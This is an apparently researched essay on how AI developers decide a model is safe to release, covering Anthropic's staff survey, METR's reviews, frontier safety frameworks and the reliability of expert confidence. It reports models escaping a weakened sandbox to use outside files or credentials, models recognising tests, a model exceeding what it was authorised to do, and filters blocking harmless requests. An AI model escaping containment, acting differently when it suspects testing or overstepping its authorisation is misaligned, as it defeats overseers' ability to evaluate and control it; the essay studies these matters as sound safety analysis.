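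That is an impressive record for stated criteria, but SUBSAFE covers a narrow danger. It is designed to keep water out of the hull and to let the boat surface if water gets in, and engineers know which parts matter for that. The program also includes frequent audits and constant training, so the criteria alone don't explain the record.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism. Tim Kelly, who developed a widely used notation for safety arguments, had already complained in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008) about cases that engineers write after the design is finished, to excuse it, but he regarded these as misuse. Rushby replies in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that reviewers can counter confirmation bias by looking for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a step in the argument if they were true. Someone who works through a checklist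 can be biased too, and their judgment is harder to criticize because the reasons for the checklist are usually not written down.

Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", and to make them short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft. The new name would at least remind those people to look for risks. But QinetiQ had already reviewed the Nimrod's safety case independently, and defenders of safety cases who rely on review to catch bias still have to explain what would make the next reviewer look harder.

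## How do AI developers decide that a model is safe to release?

The largest AI developers write the rules under which they release their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework listing the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards such a model would need. Their staff test each new model for those abilities, and senior people then decide which safeguards apply and whether to release it. The listed abilities and the pass marks on tests are stated criteria. But models now do so well on many of the tests that developers have to rely on judgment to decide whether an ability is present.

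### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 16 staff

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report that developers publish with a new release, explains how the company decided to release it. Specialist teams tested the model and wrote up their findings, and another internal team criticised the write-up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

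Anthropic had to determine, among other things, whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. A model that could do this would have crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company's policy at the time would then have required a level of security that it already had, and a written case showing that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

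Anthropic had built tests to rule this ability out. In one, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. The threshold was a 100-fold speed-up, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The model reached 190-fold with the standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. On another set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4, and the model scored 0.61. It fell short on a few tests, such as the harder part of a compiler-writing task, but Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated, meaning that scores were too high to rule the ability out.

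A high score on these tests left open whether the model could replace a researcher, who also has to manage projects lasting weeks and decide what is worth doing, so Anthropic turned to its survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tooling, was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had not decided in advance which answers would rule this out, but it "would broadly expect" many staff to say yes if the model had crossed the threshold.

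Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with these, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 out of 16.

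That summary was not quite right. When METR asked about the follow-up during its review, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended. Anthropic thought that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed saying instead that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

Even a real 0 out of 16 would be weak evidence. Suppose Anthropic had drawn the 16 at random from a large technical staff and they had answered independently. If 17% of the staff believed that the model met the threshold, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 would say so (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The survey would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in six of the staff believed this. For the original five out of 16, the same kind of calculation gives a 95% range from about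 11% to 59%.

These figures measure the staff's opinions, not the probability that the model can replace a researcher. A larger sample would measure those opinions more precisely, but Anthropic could ask all its staff and still get the wrong answer if they all underestimated what better tooling could do. The 16 also weren't a random sample. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, though it recognised that lighter users would know less about the model.

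METR also objected to how Anthropic ran the survey. Staff could see from the title and opening line that it would help to rule the next safety level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could nudge people towards low estimates. It thought contacting only those whose answers implied a higher risk could do the same, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Nobody would have found out if some of the eleven had misread the question in the other direction.

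METR rated several of these problems as significant. It rated none as critical, but only because it had evidence of its own. If it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because AI research could speed up enormously before a model replaced anyone completely, for instance if models ran all the experiments and people still chose the direction.

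Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had raised similar objections when Anthropic relied on a staff survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. That time Anthropic did have a rule, which was to rule the ability out if most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt replied that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model *could* do the job, that would be considerable evidence that it could. He wanted a lower bar, tasks that take a person a week or two, and respondents who had used the model for at least that long. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 31% of the first answers were of the kind that worried him.

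Like METR, Greenblatt relied on evidence from outside the system card and thought that Anthropic had probably reached the right conclusion. He thought it would be fairly reasonable for a company to say openly that it could no longer evaluate these abilities well and was giving its best guess. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took much the same view of the next model, agreeing with the release but arguing that Anthropic's process was breaking down.

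Anthropic had some better evidence than the survey in its logs of the model's use inside the company. These contained a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A model that fails such tasks cannot fully replace the researcher, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Anthropic gave no counts in the card, but a count of these failures, with descriptions of the tasks, would have been easier for an outsider to assess than the survey.

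Anthropic called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model". It therefore wrote a sabotage risk report to the standard its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so the decision to release the model depended much less on the 16 answers than it first appears. But the survey's weakness did matter in a separate, later risk report, where Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence for the claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

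### New commitments and a new threshold

Anthropic's release rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote the same month. Earlier versions required specified safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold, and Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not provide them. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which outsiders may review, in place of some of the old commitments.

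This weakens the connection between a finding and its consequences. Under the old rule, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have been very expensive for Anthropic, which gave the company a reason to find that the model had not. With less at stake, Anthropic may find it easier to be frank, but a frank finding protects people less if the company does not have to act on it.

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is far more demanding than replacing one entry-level researcher. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects that AI has doubled the pace at which its models improve.

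Zinner explains that a doubling, under the policy, means Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This definition covers the case that METR said Anthropic had missed, in which models greatly speed up research while people still direct it.

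The policy also distinguishes a doubling in the pace of progress from a doubling in researchers' productivity. This matters because staff give very high estimates of their own productivity gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the same period, the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The two measures can differ because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

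### Has the pace doubled?

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

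The next system cards reached the same conclusion as the public report. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

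By then METR was already examining the question, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It published its findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

On 9 November, four days after METR published this, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus for its stock market flotation to state that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is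 about the direction of the company's research.

Mowshowitz objects to the first statement. In thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he cites an estimate of 1.88 for the acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and adds that 32 of 100 fits to the data gave a figure of 2 or more. He concludes that Anthropic cannot rule out a doubling and has to treat the model as having met the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

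Much of this disagreement comes from a missing standard of evidence. People can agree on the threshold of "twice as fast" and on the estimate of 1.88 and still disagree about what to conclude. The interval around that estimate includes figures both below and above 2, so Anthropic does not have to act yet if a doubling must first be shown with 95% confidence, but must act now if a doubling must first be *ruled out* with 95% confidence. On a "more likely than not" standard, it would narrowly avoid having to act. Requiring a doubling to be ruled out makes the most sense for a threshold intended as an early warning, and by that standard Mowshowitz is right.

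Anthropic has a good reason to rely on forecasts. Benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and Anthropic admits that it has previously recognized one only in hindsight. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and forecasts were among the material that it stopped METR from publishing. Although the criterion includes a number, Anthropic decided that it had met the criterion based on its own confidence in forecasts that the public cannot see.

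Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its standards for how the models behave. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the start of training also depends on the company's own confidence.

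### Biology, and what outside testers add

Anthropic relies on judgment for biological risks as well, although it has more tests there. In one trial for Opus 4.6, people with PhD-level expertise used the model to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning, but after further analysis and advice from experts it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, too many to trigger the warning under either threshold. Participants using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, but they had four days for the task instead of three, which makes the two models harder to compare.

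However, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to score above the rule-out mark on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next threshold but admitted that the rule-out was less clear than it would like, partly because it knows little about who might attempt an attack and what they would need.

Anthropic's current policy has two biological thresholds, and a model reaches the higher one if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this. It put Opus 5.5 below the threshold mainly because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared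 with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but asks how much higher the numbers would have to be before Anthropic decided otherwise. Without an answer, each new model can be a little more capable than the last and still be judged below the threshold.

Anthropic also asks outsiders to test its models. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but it was uncertain and based its judgment partly on what Anthropic told it about the company's own benchmarks.

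An outside opinion is worth more when the outsider can publish it freely. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 argument under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic could also veto the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review.

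METR saw far more evidence for its longer study of the pace of research, but could publish less of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's confidence instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but readers still can't check for themselves whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

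Models may also be making the tests less reliable by recognising them. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 situations inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was being tested, so the lower rate may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to detect tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring during training, records of how its staff use the model, and research into the model's internal workings.

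### OpenAI: acting on what it cannot rule out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and defines two levels of capability for each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The levels and the indicative test scores are stated criteria, but OpenAI relies on judgment to decide whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

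The framework has to cover the period before OpenAI knows which level a model has reached. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and began the release two days later, restricting the most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. It had therefore tightened its controls more than three weeks before it had evidence that they were necessary. If it had waited for proof, staff would have been using a Critical-level model with weaker protection.

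OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month concerned how the model behaved rather than what it was capable of. A model can be at a known capability level, with suitable safeguards against misuse, and still exceed what it was authorised to do. The company said the model fell short of the bar, but an outsider can't tell from this whether it set that bar before seeing the results. The decision went against the company's commercial interest, which is some reason to believe it was sincere. But the same unstated bar would offer little protection if a manager wanted to approve a model that had narrowly missed it.

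In September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a large run of reinforcement learning continues. This would move part of the sign-off from the end of training to the middle, when nobody can yet test the finished model. Developers would have to rely more on evidence about their own safeguards, such as whether the sandbox can contain the model and whether someone would notice if the model tried to get out.

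### Why doubt can be enough to add a safeguard

A developer that acts on "we cannot rule it out" needs much less evidence to add a safeguard than to go without one, because leaving out a necessary safeguard is worse than adding an unnecessary one. If it is 19 times as bad, the same ratio that lies behind a 95% rule for signing, the developer should add the safeguard whenever the chance that it is necessary is above 5%. A bare suspicion may be enough to reach 5%. To remove the safeguard, the developer needs enough evidence to bring the chance below 5%, either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that something else provides the same protection.

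Anthropic's survey, whose lowest answer was "under 50%", could have supported adding safeguards, but it gave almost no support for leaving them out.

The evaluators of Model M could use the same reasoning. After seeing the split messages, they are only 70% confident that M is safe enough, so they cannot sign under their 95% rule. Suppose the developer could add a filter that reads whole conversations and catches split requests. There is a 30% chance that the filter is needed, so it is worth adding if leaving it out when it is needed would be at least 2.3 times as bad as adding it unnecessarily. The evaluators would then have to reassess M with the filter in place.

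Under such a rule, saturated tests make safeguards easy to add and hard to remove, because a test that every model passes can raise suspicion but can't remove it. Safeguards also hinder people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic accepted in September that the filters on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests about computer security. In November it reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and said that the new safeguards were just as robust. The drop in blocks doesn't show whether the additional requests getting through are harmless or harmful. Anthropic's claim may well be true, since a better filter can let through more harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones, but checking it would require people to attack both versions equally hard and compare how often they succeed.

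This kind of precaution works best when the safeguard is fairly easy to adopt, as a filter, a restricted release or an extra report usually is. Eventually the only adequate safeguard may be to stop training or not to release the model. If doubt alone were still enough to require that, a developer with saturated tests would have to stop almost every time, and its competitors might not. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in version 3.0 committed it to this harder kind of precaution.

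### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. To allow for uncertainty, the company runs tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches these levels. When a model reaches a test's alert threshold, the company investigates further and prepares its response. If the model has reached a critical level, the company must review a safety case before release. Since September 2025, the framework has also required this review for large-scale internal use of models that reach certain critical levels for speeding up AI research.

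Google used both a stated criterion and its own judgment to assess Gemini 3 Pro's cyberattack risk, according to its November 2025 report on the model. The model had reached the stated alert threshold, and after looking more closely, the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

An alert threshold is a sensible way to build in a margin for error. A model that reaches it isn't automatically treated as dangerous, but the company can no longer rely on the test as evidence that the model is safe. The margin is useful only if the investigation that follows could realistically find that the model has reached the critical level. If every investigation concluded that the model was safe, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models were safe or the investigations were lenient.

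### How complete are the frameworks?

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based the criteria on risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. They rated how fully each framework met each criterion and combined the ratings into a percentage.

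The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate, to name capabilities at which they would pause development, or to look systematically for risks nobody had thought of.

The first of these failures makes a sign-off particularly hard to assess. If a company calls a risk "low" without defining the term, nobody can work out how strong the evidence for that claim should be. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The change was honest and cautious, but readers cannot tell whether the risk had doubled or become a hundred times larger, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic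 would refuse to release a model.

The researchers used their own judgment to choose and weight the 65 criteria, and several companies have rewritten their rules since then. The scores also measure what companies have written down, so a company can score well and still ignore its framework under pressure, or behave carefully and score badly. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next models would have earned it no credit for a written commitment to pause, because it had not made one, and so nobody outside the company could have held it to the delay.

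## How reliable is evaluators' confidence?

Under the confidence rule, Model M's developer assumes that a claim its evaluators hold with 95% confidence has a 95% chance of being true. Anyone with a record of the evaluators' past claims can test that assumption.

### Calibration

People are calibrated if the things they call 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose an evaluator gave 90% to each of 20 claims about earlier models, and later evidence has settled them all. If 18 were true, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 14 were true, the claims she called 90% likely were true just 70% of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated evaluator would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

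Overconfident evaluators lower the standard of evidence without meaning to. If M's evaluators approve it when they say they are 95% sure it is safe, but are right only 80% of the time when they say this, their actual standard is 80%. That standard treats a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, rather than the 19 times implied by 95%.

Checking very high confidence requires a long track record. An evaluator who claims 99% confidence but is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 claims in a row right. Calibration is also not enough. If nine in ten models are safe enough, an evaluator who gives every model a 90% chance of being safe enough is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the ones that aren't.

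### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were poor. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and when the expert has had long practice with prompt feedback. Experienced nurses in intensive care can sometimes tell that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it, because they have watched many infants and soon learned which ones were ill. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but the market has few regularities for them to learn. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

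Some work on AI safety meets both conditions fairly well. A red-teamer who tries an attack on M sees within seconds whether it worked, and after thousands of attempts she may have a good sense of where a model is weak. The claim about M's compliance rate is harder to judge, since the evidence comes months later, in logs that somebody has to search. Evaluators get almost no feedback on a claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and careless and careful evaluators alike will usually see none. Developers also change how they train models every few months, and cues that worked on the last model may fail on the next.

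The same person may make all three judgments and feel equally sure of each. Her skill at finding attacks is little evidence that her estimate of catastrophic risk is accurate.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR has tested how well skilled people judge the usefulness of AI in their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI on.

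The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

These programmers knew their work very well and saw quickly whether their code ran. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had never had feedback on the question the researchers asked. The researchers also took the task times from the programmers' own reports, so the same people who were wrong about the overall effect had, in a sense, given the right answer when they recorded their hours for each task.

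The slowdown was measured with older tools, and both it and the size of the error may have changed since. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) used newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these figures very weak evidence. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason, so the true gain is probably larger.

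The developers seem to have had some idea where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives a speed-up of 12% on tasks where they expected large gains, compared with 6% overall.

In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Seven people answered at least twice that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff had learned from the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less.

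METR's results show that using a tool every day is a weak qualification for measuring its effect. They don't show that staff were too relaxed when Anthropic asked 16 of them whether Claude could replace a junior researcher. A tendency to overrate AI would have pushed them towards "yes", which is the cautious answer when the aim is to rule out a capability.

### Experts' forecasts and what happened

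The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has compared experts' forecasts with outcomes on a larger scale. In 2022 it asked 169 people for forecasts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

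Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. The questions included three benchmarks and the year in which an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The four results are related, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent mistakes would be. But evaluators rely on this kind of forecast when they assume that a dangerous ability is years away.

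The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended the current trend.

Later surveys show the same lag. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what score the best AI system would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert said 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment below the post points out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. By spring 2026, the panel had raised its expectations of AI's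 impact compared with nine months earlier, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Forecasts also depend heavily on which expert a developer asks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between the panel's experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. An evaluator who honestly reports her own doubt may therefore leave out a roughly equal amount of uncertainty that comes from disagreement between experts.

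### Biological risk

Experts have been wrong about biological risk in both directions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The specialists didn't know that, by their own reasoning, they should have been much more worried.

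The next test came out the other way. In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

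| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and were the furthest off. There were only 17 of them, so the gap between them and the others could be chance. They may have been wrong because experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. The trial was also small and tested models from mid-2025. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI.

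Experts' mistakes in these studies would be hard to correct with a simple margin. Forecasters underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in a real laboratory, so assuming that experts worry too little would have reduced the first error and increased the second.

### What safety assessors say about their own work

People who assess safety cases for cars, aircraft and reactors have more experience of sign-off than anyone in AI. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 of them, with an average of 16 years in the field. (An assurance case is a safety case that may also cover other qualities, such as security.)

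All 19 relied on other people to review the case. Twelve had looked for defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Thirteen disliked methods that calculate confidence as a number, and only two had used one on a real system. One said that a number with no basis in reality was worse than none, because people who trust numbers elsewhere would trust this one. Another asked what he would tell a regulator who wanted to know where "86% confidence" had come from.

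Their suspicion has some support. Diemert and colleagues cite Graydon and Holloway, who tried to rework the published examples of such methods and mostly failed to reproduce the results or found them implausible. The effort required seems a weaker objection. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that applying one of three methods to a case with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours. They assumed five minutes to assess each piece of evidence, which sounds optimistic, but even three times as long would be about two weeks' work for one person.

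Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the disagreement. Nine of the 19 worried that different assessors would reach different results either way. Diemert and colleagues recorded these opinions but didn't measure agreement. To measure it, someone would have to give the same case to many reviewers separately and compare their verdicts, which is difficult because companies keep most real cases confidential. Until someone does this for AI safety cases, a developer can't tell how much its decision depended on who reviewed the case.

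### Employers, deadlines and colleagues

An evaluator who works for the developer has reasons to be confident that have nothing to do with whether the model is safe. Her salary, and perhaps her shares, depend on its success, and her colleagues have spent months building it. Even if she is honest, she may examine a bad result more suspiciously than a good one. Outside auditors paid by the developer have a similar problem. In the interviews, seven of the 19 assessors described safety culture as an obstacle. An assessment takes effort and may turn up problems that take more effort to fix, so some organisations would rather not do one.

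Deadlines have a similar effect. One assessor imagined a manager responding to a proposal to examine confidence more carefully with, "You're asking me basically to delay the project". If the stated criteria require 20 days of attacks and the evaluators get only four, the gap is obvious in the file. If certification rests on the evaluators' confidence instead, the cut may leave no trace, since an evaluator can report 95% confidence after four days as easily as after 20.

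Agreement among colleagues can be misleading too. Suppose that each of n evaluators makes an estimate with the same typical error, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of the error in their average, as a fraction of one person's, is:

r + (1 − r) / n

If 16 evaluators' errors are independent, the correlation r is 0 and the variance of their average is 1/16 of a single evaluator's, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls to a quarter. If r is 0.5, the fraction is about 0.53. The average of all 16 is then less accurate than the average of two independent evaluators, and adding a hundred more would hardly improve it. Errors become correlated when people read the same test report, share the same assumptions about AI, or hear the head of the team give an opinion first. Someone who sees 16 colleagues agree can't tell from that alone whether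 their errors are independent or correlated.

### What judgment is good for, and how to improve it

M's evaluator found the split-message attack because she tried something that wasn't on the list. An assessor interviewed by Diemert and colleagues had a similar experience. His organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product. When it first set out to doubt its own argument, it found about 25 problems that it had missed and that no checklist had led it to, and about 12 of them were hard to fix.

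This is the best argument for keeping judgment in a sign-off, but it supports using an expert's intuition to raise objections more than to dismiss them. Once the evaluator has found the attack, anyone can repeat her 40 attempts, however she thought of it. If she says only that she has looked hard and feels sure that nothing is wrong, she gives others nothing to repeat.

Developers can also make the estimates themselves more accurate, most easily by asking several people separately and taking the median. In the 2022 tournament, this improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one who beats five out of six. The median still did no better than extending the current trend. The gain depends on the estimates being independent, so evaluators should write theirs down before discussing them.

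Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Experts first answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, aiming for the truth to lie between the low and high values 90% of the time. Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about that often and are narrow enough to be informative. The organisers then use these scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions they need answered.

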